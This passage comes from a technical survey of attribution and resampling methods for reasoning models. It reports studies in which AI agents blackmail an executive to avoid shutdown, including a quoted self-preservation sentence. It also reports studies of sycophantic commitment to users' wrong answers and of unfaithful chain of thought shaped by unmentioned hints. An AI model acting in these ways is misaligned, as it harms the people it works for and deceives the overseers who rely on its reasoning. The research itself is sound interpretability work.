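| Text similarity | ConFETTI | 58.5% | 80.7% | 26.7% | 37.4% |
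| Text similarity | TauBench | 39.8% | 76.5% | 10.3% | 14.7% |

On TauBench, the full recursion added 33 to 71 percentage points of source recall. Following tool results back to the tool calls added at most 4 points on its own, so it isn't enough to explain the gain.

The text-similarity rows show that a method can find many of the sources in the benchmark's reference graph without measuring any influence on the model. Text similarity, the base method in these rows, only compares passages and uses nothing from inside the model that wrote them, yet chaining nearly doubles its source recall on TauBench. The attention weights also came from Llama or another open model, although GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations. When Tang and colleagues had Llama rewrite the assistant's turns, chaining still raised source recall on TauBench from 31% to 89%, though this was measured only on the 398 phrases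 whose sources survived the rewriting.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causal graph. That may be enough for someone checking whether an insurance claim has any basis in the conversation.

### What the chain assumes

Chaining multiplies scores along each path, so it assumes that a sentence passes on its influences in the same proportions to everything that draws on it. This can fail when a sentence has several independent properties. Suppose p1 in our example is an instruction to reply in French and p2 gives a price. The reasoning sentence g1 repeats the price in French, so most of its words depend on p1. The answer g2 is just a number, and it draws on g1 for the price. Chaining gives the French instruction 66% of the credit, although changing the language would not change the number. The direct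 shares had the right ranking in this case.

Using tokens as nodes makes this less likely, because the answer can then draw mainly on the price token, whose own credit goes mostly to p2. Walker and Ewetz defend the linear model as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a description of the network's computation, and point out that many established attribution methods make similar simplifications. That is a fair defense of using the scores as a guide, but it doesn't help us recognize a case like the French instruction.

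#### Dropping negative effects

CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which removes some real influences. Suppose a prompt sentence makes a line of reasoning less probable, and that line makes the answer less probable. The two negative effects multiply to a positive one, so the prompt sentence indirectly makes the answer more probable, but CAGE deletes both links.

Keeping negative scores also causes problems. A row with scores of 0.50 and −0.49 sums to 0.01, so scaling the row to sum to 1 would turn the scores into 50 and −49. Walker and Ewetz report that without scaling, negative scores make the signs flip repeatedly along a path and can erase the credit of important sentences. They note that older methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, suppress negative signals for similar reasons.

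They tested these choices on 100 MoreHopQA problems. The table shows RISE scores.

| Model and base method | No chaining | Full CAGE | Chaining without scaling | Chaining with raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, sentence removal | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Qwen 3 14B, sentence removal | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

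(For raw scores, Walker and Ewetz ran row attribution again with the negative values included, which gave 0.246 in the first row and 0.182 in the last.) Full CAGE is clearly best with sentence removal. With attention × integrated gradients, chaining does slightly better without scaling, so the paper's statement that relaxing either rule consistently worsens the results isn't quite right.

#### Making the credit add up

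Scaling also hides how strong an influence was. A row with raw scores of 2.0 and 1.0 and a row with raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 both become 0.67 and 0.33. A token that the model would have written after almost any prompt therefore still distributes a full unit of credit.

The two-choice model shows this in an extreme form. If we treat its feature as the only item in the prompt, the feature must eventually receive all the credit. It gets 100% at a strength of 0.4 and would also get 100% at 0.004, where it has hardly any effect.

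Walker and Ewetz defend scaling because it keeps the totals stable. They found that without it, values could grow so much along the paths that one sentence outweighed the ones they wanted to explain. They also cite attention rollout, an earlier method that makes a similar assumption about attention between layers.

Another way to make credit add up is to scale the links that leave each token instead of those that enter it. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this on a token graph built from attention weights. Attention weights already sum to one over the tokens that a position attends to, but the total attention that a token later receives can be much more or less than one. The paper's method, FlowTracer, first calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer. It then rescales the outgoing links so that each token passes on exactly what it receives,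 and only along paths that lead to the answer.

If we use the table's scores as link weights in our example, CAGE sends 0.70 of the answer's credit through g1. FlowTracer starts with equal amounts at p1 and p2. It sends 85% of p1's flow (0.56 out of 0.66) and 41% of p2's (0.14 out of 0.34) through g1, so g1 carries 0.63 in total. The two methods give different results from the same links because their designers chose different totals to conserve, and neither total is measured in the model.

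#### Multiplying effects on a given text

Even without these problems, each link would still describe how the earlier text changed the probability of a token that is already in the text. In the two-choice model's text "A, yes", removing the feature lowers the log-probability of A by 0.180 and that of "yes" by 0.022. Replacing A with B lowers the log-probability of "yes" by 1.52. Chaining these unscaled effects gives 0.022 + 0.180 × 1.52 = 0.295.

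This number is hard to interpret. If we remove the feature and let the model choose both tokens, the log-probability of "yes" falls by 0.165. The chain multiplies a change in the log-probability of A by the effect of swapping A for B, but it doesn't weight the two possible answers by how often the model would write A or B. We also had to put B into the text to calculate it. CAGE's sentence-removal method replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, so its links describe what happens when a sentence is missing, not when the model writes a different one.

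Chaining therefore links the network's passes but leaves out the sampling choice made between them. In the earlier example of the algebraic proof, chaining would attribute the conclusion strongly to a prompt that favored algebra, even if a geometric proof would have reached the same conclusion.

The developers mostly answer that they are asking a different question. Pan and colleagues describe their score as a measure of how much of a token's representation reaches the target, rather than a direct causal effect. They use deletion tests to check that the score predicts causal importance, but these tests also hold the response fixed. Tang and colleagues likewise set out to explain a completed transcript.

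There is some evidence that chained scores can predict changes in newly generated text. Dong and colleagues used FlowTracer to rank tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions to school mathematics problems. They then blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model generate again.

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
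| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking contains useful information about what the model will write. But high-flow tokens were often punctuation, line breaks, operators and variable names, and blocking these may disrupt the model in ways largely unrelated to the reasoning they carried. The experiment also blocks access to tokens instead of replacing them with others the model might have chosen.

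### Correct credit at every step, but not for the whole text

In their ICML paper *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) prove that, for one precise notion of credit, attribution can be exactly right at every step and still be wrong for the whole text.

Counterfactual credit attribution is defined for a model that can draw on a set of documents, such as a search database, and that returns both a text and a list of documents it credits. For each document, the distribution of texts across the runs that don't credit it must be close to the distribution the model would produce if the document weren't in the set. A document that the model always credits meets this requirement automatically.

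"Close" has an exact meaning with two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For any set of texts $E$, the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ under the two distributions must satisfy

$$P(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(E) + \delta$$

and the same with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. At $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, the distributions must be identical.

A natural plan is to enforce this requirement at each next-token step and credit every document that any step credited. Cohen and Zhang's counterexample has one document and two tokens, a and b. The first token is a with probability $p$ and b otherwise, whether or not the document is available, and the model gives no credit for it. The second token depends on the first:

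| First token | Second token with the document | Second token without it |
|---|---|---|
| a | a with credit, or b without credit (50% each) | b |
| b | a with credit | a |

Every step meets the requirement exactly. The document has no effect on the first token. After a, the uncredited runs always continue with b, just as they would without the document. After b, the model always credits the document, so there are no uncredited runs to check.

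When the document is available, the only whole text that goes uncredited is "ab". Without the document, the model writes "ab" with probability $p$ and "ba" with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.01, "ab" makes up 100% of the uncredited runs but only 1% of the runs without the document. Cohen and Zhang can violate the requirement for any $\varepsilon$ and any $\delta$ below 1 by making $p$ small enough.

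The proof depends on the sampling step because whether the model gives credit at the second token depends on which first token it sampled. Selecting the runs without credit therefore also selects the runs that began with the token "a", even though the document didn't influence that choice. At each separate step, the first token is already fixed, so this selection can't occur.

Differential privacy, a standard guarantee that one person's data has little effect on an algorithm's output, uses the same measure of closeness but doesn't select runs by whether credit was given. The guarantee therefore extends from single steps to whole texts, though the permitted difference grows with the text's length.

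For $\delta = 0$, Cohen and Zhang also give a lower bound on the whole text's $\varepsilon$. For any uncredited text, they multiply the chances of giving no credit at each step and divide by the overall chance of giving no credit. The bound is the natural logarithm of this ratio minus the number of tokens times the single-step $\varepsilon$. In the counterexample, the ratio is (1 × 0.5) / (0.5$p$) = 1/$p$, which is 100 when $p$ is 0.01, so the whole text's $\varepsilon$ must be at least 4.6.

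The theorem doesn't apply directly to CAGE, FlashTrace or Tokengeist, because they assign graded scores within one text, while Cohen and Zhang's requirement concerns yes-or-no credit over all the texts a model might write. Extending chained scores to all those texts would require a separate argument that the steps combine correctly.

Adding credit to a finished model is also hard. Cohen and Zhang prove that for $\delta = 0$, an algorithm that can only query the model may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text, if it must leave the model's writing unchanged and not give much more credit than necessary. Their proof uses models for which credit is required for a document with almost no effect on the output, so they ask whether this requirement is the right definition of credit. They also leave open whether a simple extra condition on the next-token step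 would guarantee proper credit for the whole text.

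## What does regenerating the text from a chosen point show?

Attribution scores for one text may not hold for other texts the model could have written, so researchers use resampling to generate some of those texts. They have the model continue many times from just before a chosen sentence and many times from just after it, then compare how these continuations, or rollouts, end. Bigelow and colleagues did this token by token in *Forking Paths*, but studies of long reasoning mostly do it sentence by sentence.

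In the two-choice model, about 60 of 100 rollouts from the start begin with A and 40 with B. On average, 54 of the first group and 8 of the second end in "yes". The rollouts therefore estimate the 0.900 chance of "yes" after A and also the 0.198 chance after B, which neither circuit graph contained.

This comparison is causal for the same reason a randomized trial is. All the rollouts share the same text up to the cut, and only the sampler's random draws determine which get A, so no earlier difference between the groups can explain why "yes" answers are more common in one group.

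### Forced answers and rollouts

A method that needs less compute is to stop the model before and after a sentence and make it answer immediately. The change in its answers is the sentence's forced-answer importance. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues compared this measure with resampling, and one of their examples shows why the two can give different results.

The problem is to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 becomes 110, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. The share of rollouts that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this rise, because sentence 13 only proposes the calculation and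 gives the model no new result to answer with.

Rollouts have the opposite limitation because they don't show whether the model could already answer at the chosen point. Suppose a model can reliably multiply 17 by 23 when it writes out the steps but not otherwise. Nearly all of its rollouts will succeed, even those that start from the first sentence, although the model would fail if it had to answer immediately.

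In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled mathematics solutions by small Qwen3 models at every step and tracked the chance of a correct answer. In 24% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's solutions, most rollouts were correct from the first step onward. This rose to 61% with the model's "thinking" mode on, which makes it reason at length. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly by ensuring that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the rollouts from the first step contain all of the reasoning. The result therefore shows that success was likely from the start, but the model may still have needed every line of its reasoning to reach the answer.

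### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten problems from the MATH benchmark, for a total of 20 reasoning texts. They generated 100 rollouts per sentence at temperature 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. Rollouts from just after one sentence also serve as rollouts from just before the next, so each position needs only one batch.

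They measured the counterfactual importance of a sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $T_i$ is the sentence the model writes in place of $S_i$. The distribution $p(A)$ is over final answers in rollouts that keep $S_i$, and the other distribution is over final answers in rollouts where $T_i$ differs from $S_i$ in meaning. The KL divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is $\sum_a P(a)\log\big(P(a)/Q(a)\big)$, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different.

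A small network turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so the filter discards about half of the rollouts.

In the two-choice model, the counterfactual importance of A is 1.37, because it compares the answers after B with those after A. Without the filter, the replacement is often A again, and the score falls to 0.28. The unfiltered score measures how much writing A changed an outcome that was already fairly likely, while the filtered score measures how much would change if the model wrote something else.

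At temperature 0.1, the filtered score is still 1.37 and the unfiltered score is below 0.001. But only about 2 of 100 rollouts would begin with B, which is far too few to estimate what happens after it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts contain a different sentence.

### Which sentences score highest?

In the MATH solutions, planning sentences and what Bogdan and colleagues call uncertainty management had the highest average scores. Uncertainty management includes backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"). Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although they make up more than half of all sentences. The same pattern appeared in 20 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

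The filter may be part of the reason. "So the total is 19 bits" and "So the total is 20 bits" probably have very similar vectors, so a replacement that changes only the number could count as the same sentence. The filter would then discard the rollouts in which a calculation came out differently, making calculations look less important than they are.

The pattern also depends on the task. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* (JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz) applied the method to 18 invented court cases with ambiguous evidence and found that the important sentences were mostly recalled facts. This is plausible, because a verdict depends on which evidence the model brings up, whereas solving a mathematics problem often depends on the choice of method.

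Du, Hoyle and colleagues also found that sentences managing uncertainty often mattered in correct solutions. In incorrect ones, sentences stating the final answer changed the outcome most often, although this type of sentence had the lowest average importance in *Thought Anchors*. With thinking mode off, the small Qwen model seems to have often made up a wrong answer at the end.

Rollouts can also link one sentence to another. Bogdan and colleagues compared rollouts that kept an earlier sentence with rollouts that resampled it, counting how often a sentence similar to a given later one appeared in each. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the chance of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 39 percentage points. These links resemble the edges of a token graph, but they describe what the model tends to write next, not the probability of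 existing text.

### Comparison with attention

Bogdan and colleagues checked resampling against two methods that use the model's internal computations. One is attention suppression, their name for the masking method described earlier, which keeps the text fixed.

The other looks for receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few sentences. For each head, the researchers averaged the attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out the four right after it. They picked the heads with the most uneven averages. These heads attended more to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking than to calculations and recalled facts.

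A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the sentence's effect on later sentences in the rollouts, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 texts. Receiver-head scores had a correlation of 0.19 with attention suppression, about as weak as the correlation between attention suppression and resampling.

The correlations are positive in nearly every text, which is unlikely to be due to chance, so the three methods measure something in common. But a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in another. Random error in the rollouts lowers the correlation somewhat, but some of the agreement could come from a sentence's position, which affects how much attention it can receive. JeaniceK and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of 0.23 between attention and resampling in legal reasoning, and little overlap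 between the sentences that different methods ranked highest.

Disabling the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, lowered accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 64% to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37%. When only 256 heads were disabled, accuracy fell to 49% for receiver heads and 53% for the others. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads for solving problems, but the experiment doesn't show that they carry the influence of the sentences that resampling ranks highest.

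### Ideas that come back

Counterfactual importance can understate a sentence's effect if the model writes the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. They resample from the target sentence and search the new text for the sentence most similar to it. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample from that matching sentence. The score is the number of times the idea survives before it disappears.

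They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

The only change is that no later sentence may resemble $S_i$ either. The measure therefore compares rollouts that contain the sentence with rollouts that never express its idea.

Keeping only the rollouts in which a removed idea doesn't return solves one problem but weakens the analogy with a randomized trial, because the selection depends on what happens after the cut. Suppose we remove a plan to blackmail someone. In half of the rollouts, the model rereads a compromising email, writes the plan again and carries it out. In the other half, it does none of these things. The plan then gets a high score because the rollouts without it contain no blackmail, even if rereading the email is what made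 the difference. Resampling only the plan when it returns helps, because the rereading stays in the text. But some rollouts may return to the plan however often researchers resample it, and these drop out of the comparison. A high score for a persistent idea is therefore less certain than it looks.

### The blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from earlier work on misbehaving AI agents. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

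For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labeled the role of each sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences took more rounds to remove and had larger effects once they were gone. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between the categories.

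If two outcomes were equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points. But two batches of 100 rollouts from the same point would show an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance. Scores below that suggest the researchers pooled many rollouts or the outcome was often nearly settled already. In the latter case, hardly any sentence could have changed the outcome, so a low score would be weak evidence about self-preservation in particular.

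Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements are probably rationalizations and not a meaningful driver of blackmail. They describe this as a null finding and note that a model's internal state may differ from what it writes. Even after a sentence about survival is removed, the model still has the prompt's instruction to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, as well as the emails announcing the shutdown. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't need to write such a sentence to blackmail Kyle, but it can't rule out that the prospect of being wiped influenced the decision.

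### Sentences the model could have written

Researchers can also insert a sentence, instead of removing one, and see whether the outcome changes. In earlier studies, they often wrote the new sentence by hand. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

Researchers tried to discourage a model from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in another context. For the on-policy edits, the researchers sampled many candidate sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They repeated the experiment in a scenario where the model might report an executive's misconduct.

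The effects of off-policy edits on the final outcome clustered near zero. On-policy edits had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior entirely. The immediate effects, which a language model judged from the text just before and after the edit, were less different:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan shifted | Reporting, no effect | Reporting, plan shifted |
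|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, sampled sentences shifted the plan only three percentage points more often than handwritten ones. The difference in final outcomes was much larger, perhaps because the model tends to return to its old plan after a handwritten sentence.

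Off-policy sentences can also fail to fit the surrounding text. In one text, the model had written that only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on describing Kyle's keycard, since there was little to doubt. Such an edit can have no effect even on a model that would change course if it generated a relevant doubt itself.

On-policy editing works only where the model sometimes produces a suitable sentence. If the model never expresses doubt at some point in the text, the method can't be used to test what doubt would do there. The points that remain may be those where the model was already uncertain, which could explain some of the larger effect.

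### Cost and random error

An average text in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences. Generating 100 rollouts for each sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens, as estimated earlier, or about 600 million for all 20 texts. Macar and colleagues consider this amount of computation the main limitation of resampling, and suggest that for now the method is better suited to analyzing a model's output afterward than to monitoring the model as it runs.

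Estimates from 100 rollouts are fairly rough. If half the rollouts end in "yes", the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such batches has a standard error of about 7 points. If the semantic filter leaves only 50 rollouts in one batch, the standard error of the difference rises to nearly 9 points, so a sentence has to change the share of "yes" answers by about 17 points to stand out clearly. Halving the standard error would take four times as many rollouts.

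Long texts make this worse. If we test 144 sentences separately at the usual 5% level, about seven will look important by chance. Stricter tests avoid most of these false positives but also miss more of the real effects.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues use 50 rollouts per step and analyze the whole text together to get more precise estimates. They measure a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for the change in expected reward after an action. In the two-choice model, with "yes" as the outcome of interest, the advantage of writing A is the rise of 0.282 in P(yes) calculated earlier. They assume that the chance of the outcome stays constant over stretches of text and jumps at a few points, and they locate these jumps statistically. All the rollouts between two jumps then contribute to the same estimate. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95%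 probability that its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1.

By this standard, consequential steps are fairly rare. In a geometry problem, the model wrote at step 220 that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this step didn't change the chance of reaching its final answer. At step 305, it wrote something similar, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

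Another way to reduce the computation is to measure the average effect of a group of similar sentences instead of the effect of each one. To study how Qwen3-8B evaluates job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then averaged the effects within each group. Describing a candidate as overqualified, for example, strongly favored rejection. The averages are reliable because each group contains many sentences, but they don't show which sentence mattered in any particular decision.

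Replacing a sentence changes both the tokens that later forward passes read and the stored activations. Resampling measures the total effect, so more rollouts wouldn't show how the sentence had its effect, either. Macar and colleagues begin to separate influences by moving reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one. Rollouts also use new random draws, so they show how often the outcome changes. Finding out whether it would have changed in the original run requires reusing that run's draws.

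### Predicting importance from activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a network's activations. If probes could predict how important a sentence is, researchers would need rollouts only to train the probes. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that probes can identify important sentences reliably and reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

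Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, trained probes to find the sentences in which a model commits to a user's wrong answer. They wrote conversations in which a user shares personal worries, asks a science question and suggests an incorrect answer. The models usually answered these questions correctly without this pressure. They generated 20 rollouts per sentence and labeled a sentence as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. A sentence that raised it by as much was a correct anchor, and all others were neutral.

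The table shows how well the probes distinguished each pair of labels. The figures are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct | Sycophantic or neutral | Correct or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 77.5% | 64.0% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 70.6% |

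However, it is hard to see how all the sentences labeled as sycophantic anchors could meet the stated definition. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Duszenko and colleagues counted 1,462 anchors, an average of about ten for each text that had any. The share of correct answers can't fall by 50 points ten times unless it recovers in between, and they found only 360 sentences that raised it by that much. This makes the accuracy figures difficult to interpret.

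Duszenko and colleagues also predicted how strongly the model favored the correct answer over the user's suggestion, and explained up to 74% of the variance. They measured this preference by adding "the answer is" after each sentence and comparing the probabilities of the options. They therefore predicted the model's preference when it was forced to answer, not what it would conclude if it kept reasoning.

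*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition of importance. The researchers used gradients to rank the steps of a correct solution, then deleted as many as they could while the model still gave the right answer when it had to answer immediately. The steps they couldn't delete counted as important. A step can be important in this sense even if the model would have written it again in most rollouts. Probes of the models' activations predicted which steps were important with at least 80% accuracy for five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text, reached at most 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

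Nikankin and colleagues take the gap between the probes and Gemini as a sign that activations contain information about importance that the text doesn't. Du, Hoyle and colleagues similarly conclude that the text only partly reveals a step's importance. In their tests, language models judging the importance of steps did far worse than random error in the rollouts could explain. Training a model for the task helped a lot on incorrect solutions but much less on correct ones.

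But a model computes its activations from the text, so whatever a probe finds in them must follow from the text and the model's weights. Nikankin and colleagues found that probes worked about as well on the activations of a different model that had only read the solution. This suggests that any capable model can get the information by reading the text, and that Gemini failed to use it when asked for a verdict.

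Probes may also need new training data for each kind of task. In the legal study, JeaniceK and colleagues trained probes to predict which verdict the model would give if it had to stop and answer. The best type of probe predicted the direction correctly for 95% of the sentences in new court cases, but results on other kinds of judgment were mixed to poor.

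## How much influence passes through the text, and how much through stored activations?

Resampling measures the combined effect of the text route and the cache route. The sampling step has zero derivative, so gradients through a finished text follow only the cache route. How much this weakens ordinary attribution depends on how the effect divides between the two routes. Gradients would miss little if a prompt influenced the answer almost entirely through the cache, but nearly everything if almost all of the influence went through the choice of words in the reasoning.

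### Blocking one route at a time

Mediation analysis, a statistical technique, splits the effect of a cause into a part that works by changing an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable is the generated text. The mediated or indirect effect (the text route) is how much the outcome changes if the text changes as the cause would make it change, while everything else stays as it was without the cause. The direct effect (the cache route) is how much the outcome changes if we add the cause but leave the text as it was.

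In the two-choice model, we can calculate both amounts by switching the feature on or off separately for each route. The table gives P(yes) for the four combinations.

| | Feature absent from the cache | Feature present in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| A or B chosen without the feature | 0.524 | 0.549 |
| A or B chosen with the feature | 0.595 | 0.618 |

Starting from the top left, the text route adds 7.0 percentage points and the cache route adds 2.5. These sum to 9.5, slightly more than the total effect of 9.4, because the choice between A and B matters a little less when the feature is also in the cache. In other cases the two routes can work in opposite directions, and then it makes no sense to divide the effect into shares.

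We can block the cache route in a real model by taking reasoning that the model wrote with a hint in its prompt, placing it after the same prompt without the hint, and letting the model continue. The network recomputes every stored activation without the hint, so the hint can influence the continuation only through the wording. We can block the text route by keeping the wording and changing the activations, either by adding a hint to the prompt afterwards or by overwriting part of the cache with activations from another run.

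Through the cache, later positions can attend either to the hint in the prompt or to reasoning tokens that the network processed with the hint in context.

### Does the cache contain more than the text?

The cache is much larger than the text, with thousands of numbers per layer at every position where the text has a single token, but its size alone doesn't show that most of the influence passes through it. In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) formalize the claim that the cache is richer than the text. They assume that a hidden vector combines $d$ basic meanings, each of which can be present, absent or negated. That allows $3^d$ different vectors at each position, and expressing one in words would take at least $d \log 3 / \log |\mathcal{V}|$ tokens, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. With $d$ = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this comes to about 378 tokens per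 position.

But this count includes vectors that no text can produce. If we apply Krishnamurthy's deterministic equation for the generation loop from the first token of the prompt, we get every stored activation from the prompt and the text alone. There are $|\mathcal{V}|^L$ possible sequences of $L$ tokens, so there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|^L$ different caches. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the text can rebuild the cache, apart from rounding differences. Kuang and colleagues do this when they train their system, by running the base model over each text to produce its cache.

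In an unmodified model, the prompt and the text determine everything in the cache. The cache is still useful in practice because it saves repeating computation. KV-PRM judges a piece of reasoning by processing one extra token against the existing cache. This takes up to 5,000 times less arithmetic than having a similar judge reread the text, and it works about as well or better.

Influence still passes through the cached activations. The reasoning text *without the prompt* can leave out much of what the activations at the same positions reflect, with a row of filler dots as the extreme case.

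### Reasoning moved to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues tested the text route with transplant resampling, their term for moving reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, the researchers picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They cut it after every sentence, appended the text up to the cut to the hint-free question, and sampled 100 rollouts.

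The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence, and the model didn't immediately backtrack when the hint was gone. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning, which is one sign of this bias. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a LessWrong post about these experiments, gives the example of a sentence whose chance of appearing rises from 5% to 10% with a hint. One such change has little effect, but a chain of thought contains many.

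A replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the same reasoning texts to two smaller models. The table shows how often each model chose the hinted answer.

| Model that continued the text | With none of the reasoning | With all of it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B (wrote the reasoning) | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31% | 77% |

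The smaller models had never processed the hint and had no access to the 14B model's activations, so the wording alone must have changed their answers. Qwen3 resisted this effect mainly on questions where it almost never chose the hinted answer to begin with.

These results are good evidence that text alone can carry a conclusion, but they don't measure how much of the hint's effect it carried. Part of the rise occurs because the texts were selected by their final answers. If we take a run of the two-choice model that produced "A, yes" and resample it at each point, the chance of "yes" is 0.618 at the start, 0.900 after A, and 1 at the end. The chance of an answer must rise overall in any text that ends with it, whether or not a hint influenced the text. The replication's control experiment found such a rise too. Reasoning that was written without a hint and reached the correct answer raised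 the 1.5B model's rate of correct answers from 33% to 91%, about as much as the hinted reasoning raised the rate of hinted answers.

Estimating the mediated effect would require a random sample of the reasoning written under the hint, including cases where the model resisted the hint. Such cases are common. The LessWrong post cites earlier work in which hints changed the full DeepSeek R1 model's answers only 4 to 15% of the time.

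The résumé study described earlier uses a broader sample. Macar and colleagues varied only the candidate's name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Chains of thought almost never mention bias based on either. But the names changed how often certain sentences appeared, and those changes correlated with the sentences' measured effects on the decision (r = 0.25).

In separate regressions for eight résumés, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black female and White male names. The mediation was statistically significant for five résumés. This is the most direct estimate so far of how much influence passes through the text, but the regressions used no resampling, so they would count a sentence as mediating the bias even if it only stated a decision the model had effectively already made. An average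 of percentages is also unstable when some of the total effects are small.

### Where the text carries nothing

The clearest evidence for influence through stored activations comes from the filler experiments in *Reading Between the Dots*, where the text can't carry any information. With enough filler before the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on adding a recalled fact to a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

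The researchers transplanted the stored activations at 100 dots in both of these tasks, as well as in the two-fact additions described earlier. The two problems in a pair differed in only one value, and the researchers tested whether the transplant made the answer to the first problem, the donor, more likely in the second.

| Task | Pairs | Rank of donor's answer, before | After | Model gave donor's answer |
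|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact plus a number | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |

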